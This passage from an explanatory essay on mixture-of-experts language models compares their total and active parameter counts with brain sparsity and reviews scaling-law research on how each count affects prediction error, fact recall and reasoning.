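| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
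| Input and output embeddings | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Feedforward networks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **671.0** | **36.6** |

The embeddings are two large tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. For each input token, the model looks up one of the first table's 129,280 rows, so nearly all of that table is idle. For output, it uses the whole second table to score every possible next token. Counting both tables as fully active gives 37.6 billion active parameters, while counting only the parameters used in the calculation gives 36.6 billion, which rounds to DeepSeek's published 37 billion.

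The router selects 8 of 256 experts, or 3.1 per cent, but the active fraction is 5.5 per cent. The difference comes from the 16.2 billion parameters that run on every token. They are only 2.4 per cent of the parameters the model stores but 44 per cent of those it uses. If *a* is the share of stored parameters that always run, and the router selects *k* of *E* experts, then:

**Active fraction ≈ a + (1 − a) × k/E**

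DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token. It always uses 2.4 per cent, and the router selects experts that hold 3.1 per cent of the remaining 97.6 per cent.

Designers choose how much computation to leave to the always-active parts. In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models with different divisions of computation between attention and experts. The share for experts that gave the best results grew with total computation, but it grew more slowly in models that selected a smaller fraction of their experts. Two models that select the same fraction of experts can therefore reasonably have different active fractions.

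The active parameter count also leaves out some of the computation in attention. Attention compares each token with earlier ones, and the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the length of the text while the number of parameters stays the same. The rule of two FLOP per active parameter therefore underestimates the computation for long texts. Moonshot calculated that doubling Kimi K2's attention heads from 64 to 128 would raise its computation by 83 per cent on a text of 128,000 tokens.

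### Current models

Developers who release a model's weights, the values of its parameters, usually publish its total and active parameter counts. The table's figures for Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from the French company Mistral, come from *Assembly of Experts* (2025), and those for Qwen3 come from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K3* gives the size of Kimi K2's successor. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) dates the *Kimi K3* report to July 2026.

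| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
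| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |

The active fraction is much lower than in 2023, but neither of the two 2026 models has a lower fraction than Kimi K2. For the four models with more than 600 billion parameters, counting total parameters instead of active ones makes a forecaster's figure for model size 18 to 32 times as large.

Kimi K3 selects a smaller share of its experts than Kimi K2 does, 16 of 896 (1.8 per cent) compared with 8 of 384 (2.1 per cent), but a larger fraction of its parameters is active because more of the model runs on every token, whichever experts are selected. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the published dimensions imply that routed experts account for about 49 billion of Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters. More than half of its active parameters therefore run on every token, compared with about a third of Kimi K2's.

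Much less is public about closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models. Sometimes the general design is known. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) classify Google's Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI has released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, but its size doesn't indicate how large OpenAI's closed models are.

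Outsiders can try to estimate a closed model's size from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this, and its results for open models give some idea of the error. It estimated between 682 billion and 1.4 trillion parameters for four versions of Kimi K2 and its close successors, which each have about a trillion, and 119 billion for a dense model with 70 billion. Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast that covers several powers of ten, but the method estimates only total parameters, not the active count.

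### Idle for one token

A parameter that is idle on one token may be in use on the next. Suppose the router picks *k* of *E* experts at random for each token. An expert then has a probability of 1 − k/E of missing any one token, and (1 − k/E)ⁿ of missing *n* tokens in a row. The expected share of experts that run at least once is:

**Share used after n tokens = 1 − (1 − k/E)ⁿ**

| Tokens processed | DeepSeek-V3 (8 of 256) | Kimi K2 (8 of 384) | Kimi K3 (16 of 896) |
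|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 32 | 64% | 49% | 44% |
| 100 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

After a sentence of 32 tokens, or about 24 words, DeepSeek-V3 would have used about 434 billion of its 671 billion parameters, including those that always run. After a page of text, it would have used almost all of them. As with neurons, the proportion in use depends heavily on how long a period is measured.

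Real routers don't choose at random, so these figures are probably too high for a single text. DeepSeek-V3 would use only 3.1 per cent of its routed experts, however long the text, if every token went to the same eight. It would use all of them after 32 tokens if each token went to eight that had not yet run.

DeepSeek's balancing method doesn't determine where a given text will fall between these limits. The biases respond to the load over a whole training batch, which mixes many texts. An expert could be used heavily in one text and not at all in another while its total load stayed normal, and only the very small penalty discourages this.

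There is evidence that experts are specialised enough for this to happen. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe the text on which each of several hundred experts was most active, then tested the descriptions on new examples. They found that experts often handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. Such an expert would rarely be used on a novel. However, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the model uses a "standing committee" of experts for every subject. Such a committee would also reduce the number of experts a text uses, since the same ones would be selected repeatedly.

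If half of DeepSeek-V3's experts received 90 per cent of the selections, the model would have used 51 per cent of its experts after 32 tokens and 73 per cent after 100, compared with 64 and 96 per cent under even routing. A few sentences would still use most of the model.

The active parameter count can also overstate how much of the model contributes to a token's result. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may produce an output close to zero. The computer still does all of that expert's arithmetic, so the count correctly measures computation, but some of that computation barely affects the result.

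### Experts with a single neuron

In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, a June 2026 preprint, Schug reduced each expert to a single artificial neuron. The largest models in the paper use less than 0.1 per cent of their feedforward parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.7 per cent, counting its shared experts and its first three layers.

Each of these neurons has two lists of parameters. It multiplies the token's numbers by the first list and adds up the products to get a single number. It then multiplies the second list by that number and by a weight from the router. The layer adds up the results from the selected neurons. Each layer has several groups of neurons working in parallel, and the router selects eight neurons from each group.

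Scoring so many tiny experts separately would use up much of the computation saved. Schug avoids this by giving each neuron a position in a grid. For a million neurons, the router calculates 1,000 row scores and 1,000 column scores, and each neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The eight best neurons must lie in the eight best rows and the eight best columns, so the router compares only 64 candidates.

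PEER, an earlier design from 2024, also had single-neuron experts, but each neuron applied a nonlinear function to its result. Feedforward networks normally need such functions because without them, several layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. Schug removed the nonlinear functions and found that selecting different neurons for different tokens made the layer nonlinear enough. With equal training computation, the new layers were competitive with PEER, dense layers and ordinary mixtures of experts.

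The 0.1 per cent figure applies only to the feedforward layers. Schug left attention dense, so the active fraction of the whole model is higher. For example, if attention and other always-active parts made up 5 per cent of a model's parameters and the model used 0.1 per cent of the rest, its active fraction would be about 5.1 per cent.

The experiments were also small, with models of at most 4 billion parameters and training budgets of at most 6×10¹⁸ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 500,000 times as much compute, assuming the usual six FLOP per active parameter for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Schug cautions that equal FLOP doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips work best on dense arithmetic.

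## Is sparse firing the same kind of sparsity as expert routing?

This question came up soon after Cotra's report. In a 2021 summary of the forecast for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI models were "not yet even 1% as big as human brains". He equated the brain with about 100 trillion parameters because it has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, came to 0.2 per cent of that. But Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, already stored more than a trillion, which is over 1 per cent. Karnofsky's claim held only because a footnote excluded mixture-of-experts models, without giving a reason.

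In the comments, a reader asked why. The research seemed to allow models a thousand times larger for the same computation, and using different parts of a model for different tasks sounded like what the brain does.

Karnofsky replied that, as he understood it, a mixture of experts is several distinct models plus a procedure for assigning problems to them. If the cost of training grows with roughly the square of a model's size, training 100 small models costs a hundredth as much as training one model 100 times their size. He compared this to using 100 mouse brains in place of one human brain, which is about 100 times the size of a mouse brain. The mixture would be cheaper to train, but he expected it to be less capable than the single large model.

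Another commenter agreed that the brain is sparse and partly modular, but thought mixtures of experts were hardly more brain-like than dense models. Distant regions of the brain exchange signals repeatedly as a person thinks, while a mixture of experts makes a single pass in which each expert works alone. In the commenter's version of the analogy, one mouse is an overworked manager who emails each job to one or two of 99 employees, and the employees can't ask questions or talk to one another. The commenter suspected that the approach was a diversion that would imitate GPT-3 at a modest saving while dense models advanced beyond it.

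### Separate models or parts of one model

The mouse comparison describes an ensemble, in which a further procedure combines the answers of several complete models or chooses between them. In a mixture of experts, the experts are parts of a single layer, which *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) places just after attention, and one expert alone can't read a sentence or produce a word. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient designs for language models, draws the same contrast with conventional ensembles.

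The second commenter's description is more accurate. Two experts in the same layer exchange no information while they process a token. But the layer then adds their outputs, and attention and experts in later layers process the sum. *L³* (2026), a paper on lookup layers, notes that the router chooses experts using the token's hidden state, the list of numbers representing it at that point, so the choice depends on the entire context and not only the current word.

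To match DeepSeek-V3, the office in the analogy would need 58 floors, one for each mixture-of-experts layer. On each floor, a manager would read the notes on earlier jobs, send the current job to eight of 256 employees, combine their work and pass the result upstairs.

The commenter also thought that experts were efficient because they could run in parallel without communicating. Separating the experts does save arithmetic, but when they sit on different machines, the computers have to send each token's numbers to the selected experts and collect the results. *L³* adds that nobody knows which experts a token will need until it reaches the layer, which makes it hard to keep idle experts in slower, cheaper memory without adding delay.

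The point about recurrence is stronger, but it also applies to dense transformers such as GPT-3, which make one pass per token too. Both kinds of model gain a form of recurrence when they generate text, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model can generate an intermediate result, then use or correct it in later passes, and a mixture-of-experts model selects experts again at every step.

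This loop is much narrower than the brain's. DeepSeek-V3 chooses each token from 129,280 possibilities, so a token carries at most 17 bits of information. The model also stores some attention results from earlier tokens, which hold far more information, but each layer can read only the results stored at that layer. A result computed at layer 40 for one token can affect layer 5 on the next token only by changing which token the model writes. In the cortex, later areas continuously send signals back to earlier ones.

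### Whether they were a diversion

The prediction that mixtures of experts would be a diversion has turned out badly. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes them as widely applied in existing language models, and all the large open models in the previous section's table use them. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that they consistently outperform dense transformers. The Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators tested a small one in *OLMoE* (2025). Their model stores 7 billion parameters, uses 1 billion per token, and beat all available models with a similar number of active parameters, as well as some larger ones, including the dense Llama2-13B-Chat. The win over Llama 2 is less impressive because that model dates from 2023 and training methods had since improved.

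The remark about modest savings was more accurate, at least for running a model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model using an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run on short texts as a dense model half its size, rather than one an eighth its size. The thousandfold increase in size that the reader hoped for hasn't happened, since the large open models store only 18 to 32 times as many parameters as they use.

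Karnofsky's decision to leave these models out seems sounder than the reason he gave for it. It is easy to build a model with a huge number of parameters if most of them do very little. Around the time of the dispute, a Chinese project demonstrated a mixture-of-experts model with 174 trillion parameters, 96,000 experts and only three layers. Its parameter count is within Cotra's range for the number of synapses in a human brain, but the model was a technical demonstration, and its size was almost no guide to what it could do.

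### How a neuron and an expert become active

Brains and mixture-of-experts models are similar at the most general level, since both use different parts for different inputs, but the details differ a good deal. The table compares the cortex with DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers.

| | Cortex | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that is active or idle | One neuron, with about 17,500 synapses | One expert, with about 44 million parameters |
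| What determines activity | The neuron's own inputs, including inhibition from nearby cells | A trained router that scores every expert in the layer |
| Number active | Varies from moment to moment | Eight routed experts per layer on every token |
| Time step | No shared step | One token |
| Input to idle units | Continues | None |

One expert has about as many parameters as 2,500 cortical neurons have synapses. The expert's 2,048 hidden units, the artificial neurons that compute its intermediate values, are closer counterparts to cortical neurons. Each has about 21,500 parameters, not far from the number of synapses on a cortical neuron. Cortical neurons can fire individually, but DeepSeek's router can only switch these units on or off in blocks of 2,048. Schug's single-neuron experts remove this difference, though so far only in small models.

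Each cortical neuron combines its own inputs and fires if its voltage crosses a threshold. No part of the cortex ranks all the neurons and picks the best. Firing neurons also excite nearby inhibitory neurons, which suppress their neighbours, so strongly driven cells tend to fire while weakly driven ones stay silent. The result can resemble a router's selection of the eight highest-scoring experts, but the number of active neurons isn't fixed. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, runs eight routed experts per layer for every token, whether it is the word "the" or part of the hardest step of a proof.

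The order of events also differs. A neuron fires or stays silent as a result of processing its inputs, whereas a router uses its own small set of parameters to choose among the routed experts before any of them has processed the token. If the router gives a low score to an expert that would have been useful, nothing later in that layer corrects the mistake.

Silent neurons still receive signals, so activity is spread thinly over nearly the whole cortex. At Lennie's firing rate, almost every neuron uses about 1 per cent of its synapses in any 100 milliseconds. In DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers, each token uses all the parameters of 3 per cent of the routed experts and none of the rest.

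Signals that arrive at a silent neuron can bring it closer to firing a moment later, or they can keep it silent, which affects the rest of the network. By contrast, an unselected expert's parameters have no effect on the token. Only the 7,168 numbers that the router uses to score that expert can affect it. During training, the token also provides no direct correction to the expert's parameters.

The active fractions of a brain and a mixture-of-experts model are hard to compare even before any measurement. Each layer of the model selects experts exactly once per token, so the active fraction for one token has a definite value, while the brain's active fraction depends on the time window chosen.

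The brain is sparse in its connections as well as its firing. A cortical neuron with 17,500 synapses connects to at most about one in a million of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. Engineers have also built networks with fixed patterns of missing connections, but *L³* reports that these have brought limited practical benefits, while mixtures of experts do better because they use different parameters for different inputs. Missing connections aren't a problem for the anchor, since a synapse count includes only the connections that exist.

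### Sparse activity inside dense models

A hidden unit in an ordinary dense network behaves more like a neuron than an expert does. The unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a function that, in common designs, turns negative totals into zero or close to zero. It can therefore receive a full set of inputs and output almost nothing. The computer has still done all the arithmetic, so a dense model has an active fraction of 100 per cent even if most of its hidden units are nearly silent.

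There is evidence that dense language models work sparsely in this sense. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposed that the feedforward layers of these models approximately perform a sparse computation, so a layer that runs only a few experts at a time could closely imitate them. Experiments on trained language models supported this.

The idea came from a mathematical connection with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a network's internal states. A sparse autoencoder describes each state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. If a layer's input on a given token involves only a few items, only the parts of the layer that respond to them should matter much for that token, and a router could in principle find those parts in advance.

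Boix-Adsera also tested the layers on Gaussian data, random numbers that lack the structure of real internal states, and the approximation no longer worked. The sparsity therefore depends on the layer's input as well as its parameters. Something similar may hold in the brain, where the set of active neurons depends on what the animal is seeing or doing.

This makes the contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models less sharp. One common argument against counting a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters is that the idle ones can't contribute to the result. Nearly all of GPT-3's parameters can contribute to every token, but if Boix-Adsera is right, many of them contribute very little to any one token. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of this low-contribution computation. A dense model still might not be able to safely discard the parts that contribute little, because different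 tokens need different parts, and small errors in each layer could build up over dozens of layers.

The forum post *Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition* describes mixtures of experts as a small step towards the brain's efficiency but raises the concern that they may limit superposition. In superposition, a dense network represents more features than it has neurons by using a pattern of many neurons for each feature and reusing neurons across patterns. The post argues that an isolated expert handles a narrower range of material and so has fewer chances to share neurons between features.

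That is plausible, but the post includes no measurements, and the loss can only be partial because attention, the shared expert and the list of numbers that each token carries through the network are common to all the routed experts. Superposition works best when few features are present at once, since patterns that share neurons otherwise interfere. The efficiency that the post attributes to dense networks therefore depends partly on sparse activity inside them.

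In a like-for-like comparison, a firing neuron should correspond to a strongly active hidden unit. The share of such units in a mixture-of-experts model must be lower than the share of units that the model runs. DeepSeek-V3 runs 3.5 per cent of the hidden units in each mixture-of-experts layer, including the shared expert. If a tenth of those were strongly active, the figure would be 0.35 per cent, close to Lennie's 1 neuron in 312 (0.32 per cent). The tenth is invented, so the match is not evidence that the brain and the model are equally sparse, but it shows how easily one can produce such agreement.

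### The Kimi K2 coincidence

One such match comes from a forum commenter, who observed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, of which 0.5 to 2.5 per cent are active at any given time, while Kimi K2 uses 3.2 per cent of its roughly 10¹² parameters in each forward pass. (Moonshot's more exact figures give 3.1 per cent.) The commenter called this a curious coincidence and wondered whether the fraction would stay roughly brain-like as models grew.

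If the fractions did correspond, the choice between stored size and working size would make little difference to a forecast that covers several powers of ten. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain's stored size is about 960 times Kimi K2's. If 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of those synapses count as active, the brain's working size is 150 to 770 times Kimi K2's.

The share of synapses active "at any given time" depends on the length of time counted, which the phrase does not specify. At Lennie's firing rate, with half of the spikes failing to transmit, 0.5 per cent of cortical synapses would be active within about 60 milliseconds and 2.5 per cent within about 320. Matching Kimi K2's 3.1 per cent would take 400 milliseconds. If neurons instead fire once a second on average, with the same failure rate, it would take 64 milliseconds. At the top of Cotra's range, two transmissions per synapse per second, it would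 take 16. Over a single millisecond, none of these rates gives more than 0.2 per cent.

There is a case for comparing one forward pass with a quarter of a second of brain activity. People read a token in about a fifth to a quarter of a second, and the comparison is at least consistent with the way Cotra measures computation. In a quarter of a second, about 2 per cent of synapses would transmit at Lennie's rate, 12 per cent at one spike a second, and 39 per cent at the top of Cotra's range. Kimi K2 falls within this range, but so does every other model in the previous section's table. The match is poor evidence of a shared principle because almost any mixture-of-experts model would fit.

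Even if the brain and Kimi K2 had exactly the same active fraction, their activity would be arranged differently. The brain's active synapses are scattered across almost all its neurons, while much of Kimi K2's active fraction consists of whole experts, and about a third of that fraction runs on every token.

One respondent to the observation took the comparison seriously but expected the model's active fraction to be lower. A leading language model knows far more than any one person and can imitate many different people, but any single task needs only a little of that knowledge. More of the model should be irrelevant at any moment, so the respondent suggested that under 0.5 per cent might have been a reasonable guess. This is a sensible reason to expect the fraction to fall as a model's knowledge broadens, but it provides little basis for estimating where the fraction should start. It also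 leaves out the parts of a model, such as attention, that run on every token whatever the subject.

Another reply dismissed the match because dense models, which use all their parameters, were still common, and because some mixture-of-experts models activate a high fraction of theirs, such as 15 per cent in the largest version of DeepSeekMoE. This is a good objection to picking out one model, but it is weaker against the idea that models move towards a brain-like figure as they grow, because the largest open models activate a much lower fraction than Mixtral 8x7B did in 2023.

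Kimi K3 is a first test of that idea. It stores 2.7 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, yet its active fraction is slightly higher because more of the model always runs. A design change was enough to raise the model's active fraction, whereas the brain's depends heavily on the energy needed to send a spike.

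## Does a model's ability follow its total or its active parameters?

Kimi K3 has more total and active parameters than Kimi K2, so if it is more capable, its size alone doesn't show which increase was responsible. Researchers try to separate the two effects by training many small models that differ in one count but not the other. Their experiments suggest that recall of facts improves mainly with total parameters, while multi-step reasoning depends more on active parameters and on having enough training data relative to total parameters.

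### Prediction error depends on both counts

Most of this research measures prediction error, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. If the error falls by 0.1, the model gives that token about 10 per cent more probability on average.

In 2022, Clark and colleagues published a scaling law that predicts a mixture-of-experts model's error from its active parameters and its number of experts. With such a law, one can calculate the model's equivalent dense size, which is the size of the dense model that would have the same error. Clark and colleagues also found that extra experts helped large models less than small ones, and concluded that extra experts would stop helping beyond a certain model size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) disputed this, partly because the earlier experiments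 had used the same amount of training data for models of every size.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the share of experts that the router selects, from 100 per cent (a dense model) down to 2 per cent. Their training budgets ran from 3×10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, so DeepSeek-V3 took about 3,000 times as much computation as their largest runs. They fitted the following formula, in which *N* is total parameters, *D* is training tokens and *A* is the share of experts selected:

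**Error = 16,600/N^0.60 + 5,460/D^0.40 + 0.46 × A^0.17 + 17.3/(A × N)^0.16 + 0.94**

*A* × *N* is roughly the number of active parameters, though it leaves out some parameters that always run, such as those in attention. The table applies the formula to two models, each with about a billion active parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Term | What lowers it | Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters, 1 expert in 20 selected |
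|---|---|---|---|
| 16,600/N^0.60 | More total parameters | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5,460/D^0.40 | More training data | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 × A^0.17 | Selecting a smaller share of experts | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 17.3/(A × N)^0.16 | More active parameters | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.94 | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Error (before rounding the terms)** | | **2.57** | **2.33** |

The two models do about the same computation on each token, but the one that stores more parameters has an error 0.24 lower, which means it gives the correct token about 27 per cent more probability. A dense model that used all 20 billion parameters would have a still lower error of 2.27. Prediction error therefore depends on both total and active parameters.

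The formula is less reliable when the active fraction is very low. It explained 99 per cent of the variation in the runs that Abnar and colleagues used to fit it, but only 68 per cent in runs they set aside, where the router selected 2 per cent of the experts.

With a fixed training budget and no limit on total size, selecting a smaller share of experts always lowered the error. The best models had more parameters in total but used fewer on each token. The lowest active fraction tested gave the lowest error, so the experiments did not identify an optimal fraction.

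Limiting the total size changes the result. For models with up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best at most training budgets. As the total grew, the best share of experts to activate for each token shrank towards zero. Abnar and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between computation per token and the amount of training text. Using fewer parameters per token lets a model train on more text within the same budget, which helps a large model that would otherwise train on too little. A small model already trains on plenty of text and loses more from doing less computation on each token.

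For a fixed total size, the paper's analysis finds that a larger training budget favours using more of the parameters, but its closing discussion states the opposite. The analysis is probably right, because Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) get a similar result in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* when memory is limited. They calculate that, for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, the best number of experts per layer falls from 16 at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP to 4 at 10²² and 1 (a dense model) at 10²³.

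### Comparing models at equal computation

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer ran one expert per token. Their scaling law covers both dense and mixture-of-experts models, which allows a comparison of the best design of each kind for the same training budget. The table shows this comparison for 10²⁰ FLOP. The active parameter counts come from the paper, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

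| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Total parameters | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.59 |
| 8 | 0.99 billion | 5 billion | 2.53 |
| 32 | 0.67 billion | 12 billion | 2.47 |

The model with 32 experts stores seven times as many parameters as the dense model and uses 60 per cent fewer on each token, yet its predicted error is 0.12 lower. Some of this gain comes from additional training data, because the model does less computation per token and can train on 24.9 billion tokens instead of 9.7 billion with the same compute budget.

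A mixture-of-experts model can even outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The researchers compared three designs with 1.1 billion parameters each: one dense, one with two experts per layer and one with four. The mixture-of-experts models used 36 and 61 per cent less computation per token than the dense model, so they could train on more text with the same total computation. Both reached a lower error than the dense model over a range of training budgets.

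Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, find the same pattern in models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. At each training budget, the best models that used a smaller fraction of their parameters had more parameters in total, fewer active ones and a lower error. By their formula, at 10²⁰ FLOP and with experts a quarter of the standard width, the best model that uses half its parameters would store about 0.6 billion and use 0.3 billion. The best model that uses 2 per cent would store about 6 billion and use 0.12 billion, with an error about 0.18 lower.

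The lowest active fraction in their range, about 2 per cent, was again the best. The researchers don't expect the trend to continue to zero, because their formula includes penalties that eventually outweigh the gains, and hardware imposes a limit sooner.

Even together, the total and active parameter counts don't determine a model's error. Sarkar and colleagues found that dividing the same parameters into smaller experts lowered the error until each expert was a quarter of the standard width. At an eighth, the error stayed level or rose slightly.

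Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, arrive at much higher active fractions, but they compare models differently. They ran 446 experiments at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. To isolate the effect of active parameters, they held the total size and the training data fixed, so a model that used more of its parameters also did more computation. If *M* is the number of active parameters, the main part of their law is:

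**Error = a/N^α + c/M^α + b/D^β + h × M/N + ε**

The terms for total and active parameters have the same exponent, α, so doubling either count shrinks its own term by the same percentage. The term h × M/N raises the error when the active fraction is high. The constant ε is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become.

If cost is ignored, the law gives a best active fraction of 43 per cent for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20 per cent for one with a trillion. When the researchers account for cost, the best range is 5 to 9 per cent, close to the fractions in many current models. All these figures are extrapolations, since the largest model the researchers used to check the law had 9 billion parameters.

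Zhao and colleagues raised the active count without changing the total by making the experts larger and fewer. This left the router with fewer combinations to choose from, which they think is why the error rose. The higher error at a high active fraction therefore doesn't mean that extra computation makes a model worse.

Theory gives active parameters a larger role than these experiments do. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error of a simplified mixture-of-experts model that learns a smooth function from examples. How much data the model needs to keep the error low depends mainly on how many parameters are active. Extra experts add only a small routing term, proportional to k × (1 + ln(E/k)) when the router selects *k* of *E* experts. With eight selected, going from 256 experts to 384 raises this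 term by 9 per cent.

The theory and the experiments are compatible because the limit describes the worst case. Zoubeirou a Mayaki notes that experts can do better by specialising in patterns in the data. The measured benefit of extra total parameters probably depends on language having such patterns, so it may not carry over equally to every kind of task.

### Facts and reasoning

A model can store a fact in an expert that it rarely uses, as long as the router selects that expert when the fact is relevant. But a step of reasoning can use only the parameters that run on the current token. This suggests that adding experts would help more with facts than with reasoning.

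*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) reports that adding experts affects memorisation and reasoning differently, and offers a theoretical explanation. According to Abnar and colleagues' summary, performance on memorisation tasks kept improving as the number of experts grew, while performance on complex reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same number of total parameters. This is a demanding comparison for mixture-of-experts models, since a dense model of equal total size does much more computation per token.

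Abnar and colleagues found a smaller difference in their own experiments. Models with the same prediction error got similar scores on tests of general knowledge and language understanding, regardless of how many of their experts they used. Denser models did slightly better on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. The researchers suggest that denser models benefit from doing more computation on each token, and that the gap might narrow with larger training budgets.

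Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested the difference more directly. They trained models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number the router selected from 2 to 16. For memorisation, they used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely ending for a short passage. For reasoning, they used the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and a more varied version called GSM-Plus.

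Adding experts while selecting the same number reduced prediction error steadily and raised scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Scores on GSM8K rose at first but then fell, even though prediction error was still falling. Ranking these models by prediction error alone would therefore have put some of them in the wrong order for mathematics.

The best active fraction for mathematics also depended on the amount of computation. Among models with few active parameters, those that selected a smaller share of their experts did better at both mathematics and recall, but among models with many active parameters, those that selected a larger share did better at mathematics. The researchers found the same reversal on two programming tests, using separate models they had trained mostly on Python code.

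Nakamura and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, reasoning benefits from more computation per token. Among models with equal prediction error, those with more active computation were better at mathematics. Selecting more but smaller experts made little difference when the number of active parameters stayed the same.

Second, each expert trains on less of the data when there are more experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly and selects 2 of 8 experts, each expert trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 2 of 256, each trains on only about 1 billion, which may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a general method.

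This second problem should shrink with more data. Reasoning scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 tokens per total parameter, so its low active fraction did not necessarily weaken its reasoning in this way. The researchers say that larger datasets could favour lower active fractions, even for reasoning.

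The difference may not come entirely from using mixtures of experts. In these experiments, changing the learning rate or the initial parameter values produced similar gaps between memorisation and reasoning. HellaSwag is an odd test of memorisation, because choosing a sensible ending takes some inference as well as knowledge.

The link between facts and total parameters seems to hold in much larger models. Using only recall of obscure facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated Kimi K2 and its close successors to be roughly 6 to 12 times as large as a dense model with 70 billion parameters. If recall depended on active parameters, Kimi K2 should have appeared smaller than the dense model, since it uses less than half as many parameters on each token. Differences in training data could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

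### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in reasoning, which could remove a weakness left by the initial training. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by training their models on practice problems from GSM8K with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from those that score better than the group's average. Scores improved, but models with too many total parameters still did worse than models with fewer.

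More computation at run time didn't remove the difference either. When the researchers took each model's most frequent answer from 128 attempts at every problem, scores again rose, but the decline at high total parameter counts remained. So the result holds after reinforcement learning and repeated sampling, at least on one mathematics test and for models far smaller than those companies release.

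Each time a model answers a question again, it starts from the beginning, so repeated attempts differ from longer reasoning. Abnar and colleagues tested longer reasoning with existing models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family. Before each GSM8K problem, they showed the model ten worked examples, which they had rewritten to be shorter or longer. The models tended to copy the length of the examples, so the researchers could control how much reasoning the models wrote.

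Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of the answer, from 20 to 70 per cent for a dense model with 14 billion parameters but only from 1 to 5 per cent for one with half a billion. The mixture-of-experts model in the same family gained more accuracy per extra word than the trend for dense models would predict from its number of active parameters.

One plausible explanation is that a longer answer lets the model use more of its stored parameters as well as more computation. If so, active parameters limit how much a model can work out in one step but not over many steps.

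The evidence for this is thin, though. Abnar and colleagues tested only one mixture-of-experts model, which may have differed from the dense models in its training as well as its design. The answers averaged at most about 70 words, much shorter than the reasoning current models write before answering a hard question. They also measured how quickly accuracy improved with length, which doesn't show whether long reasoning would let a model with a low active fraction catch up with a denser one.

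### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb gives a quick estimate of equivalent dense size:

**Equivalent dense size = √(total parameters × active parameters)**

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the result is always halfway between the total and active counts.

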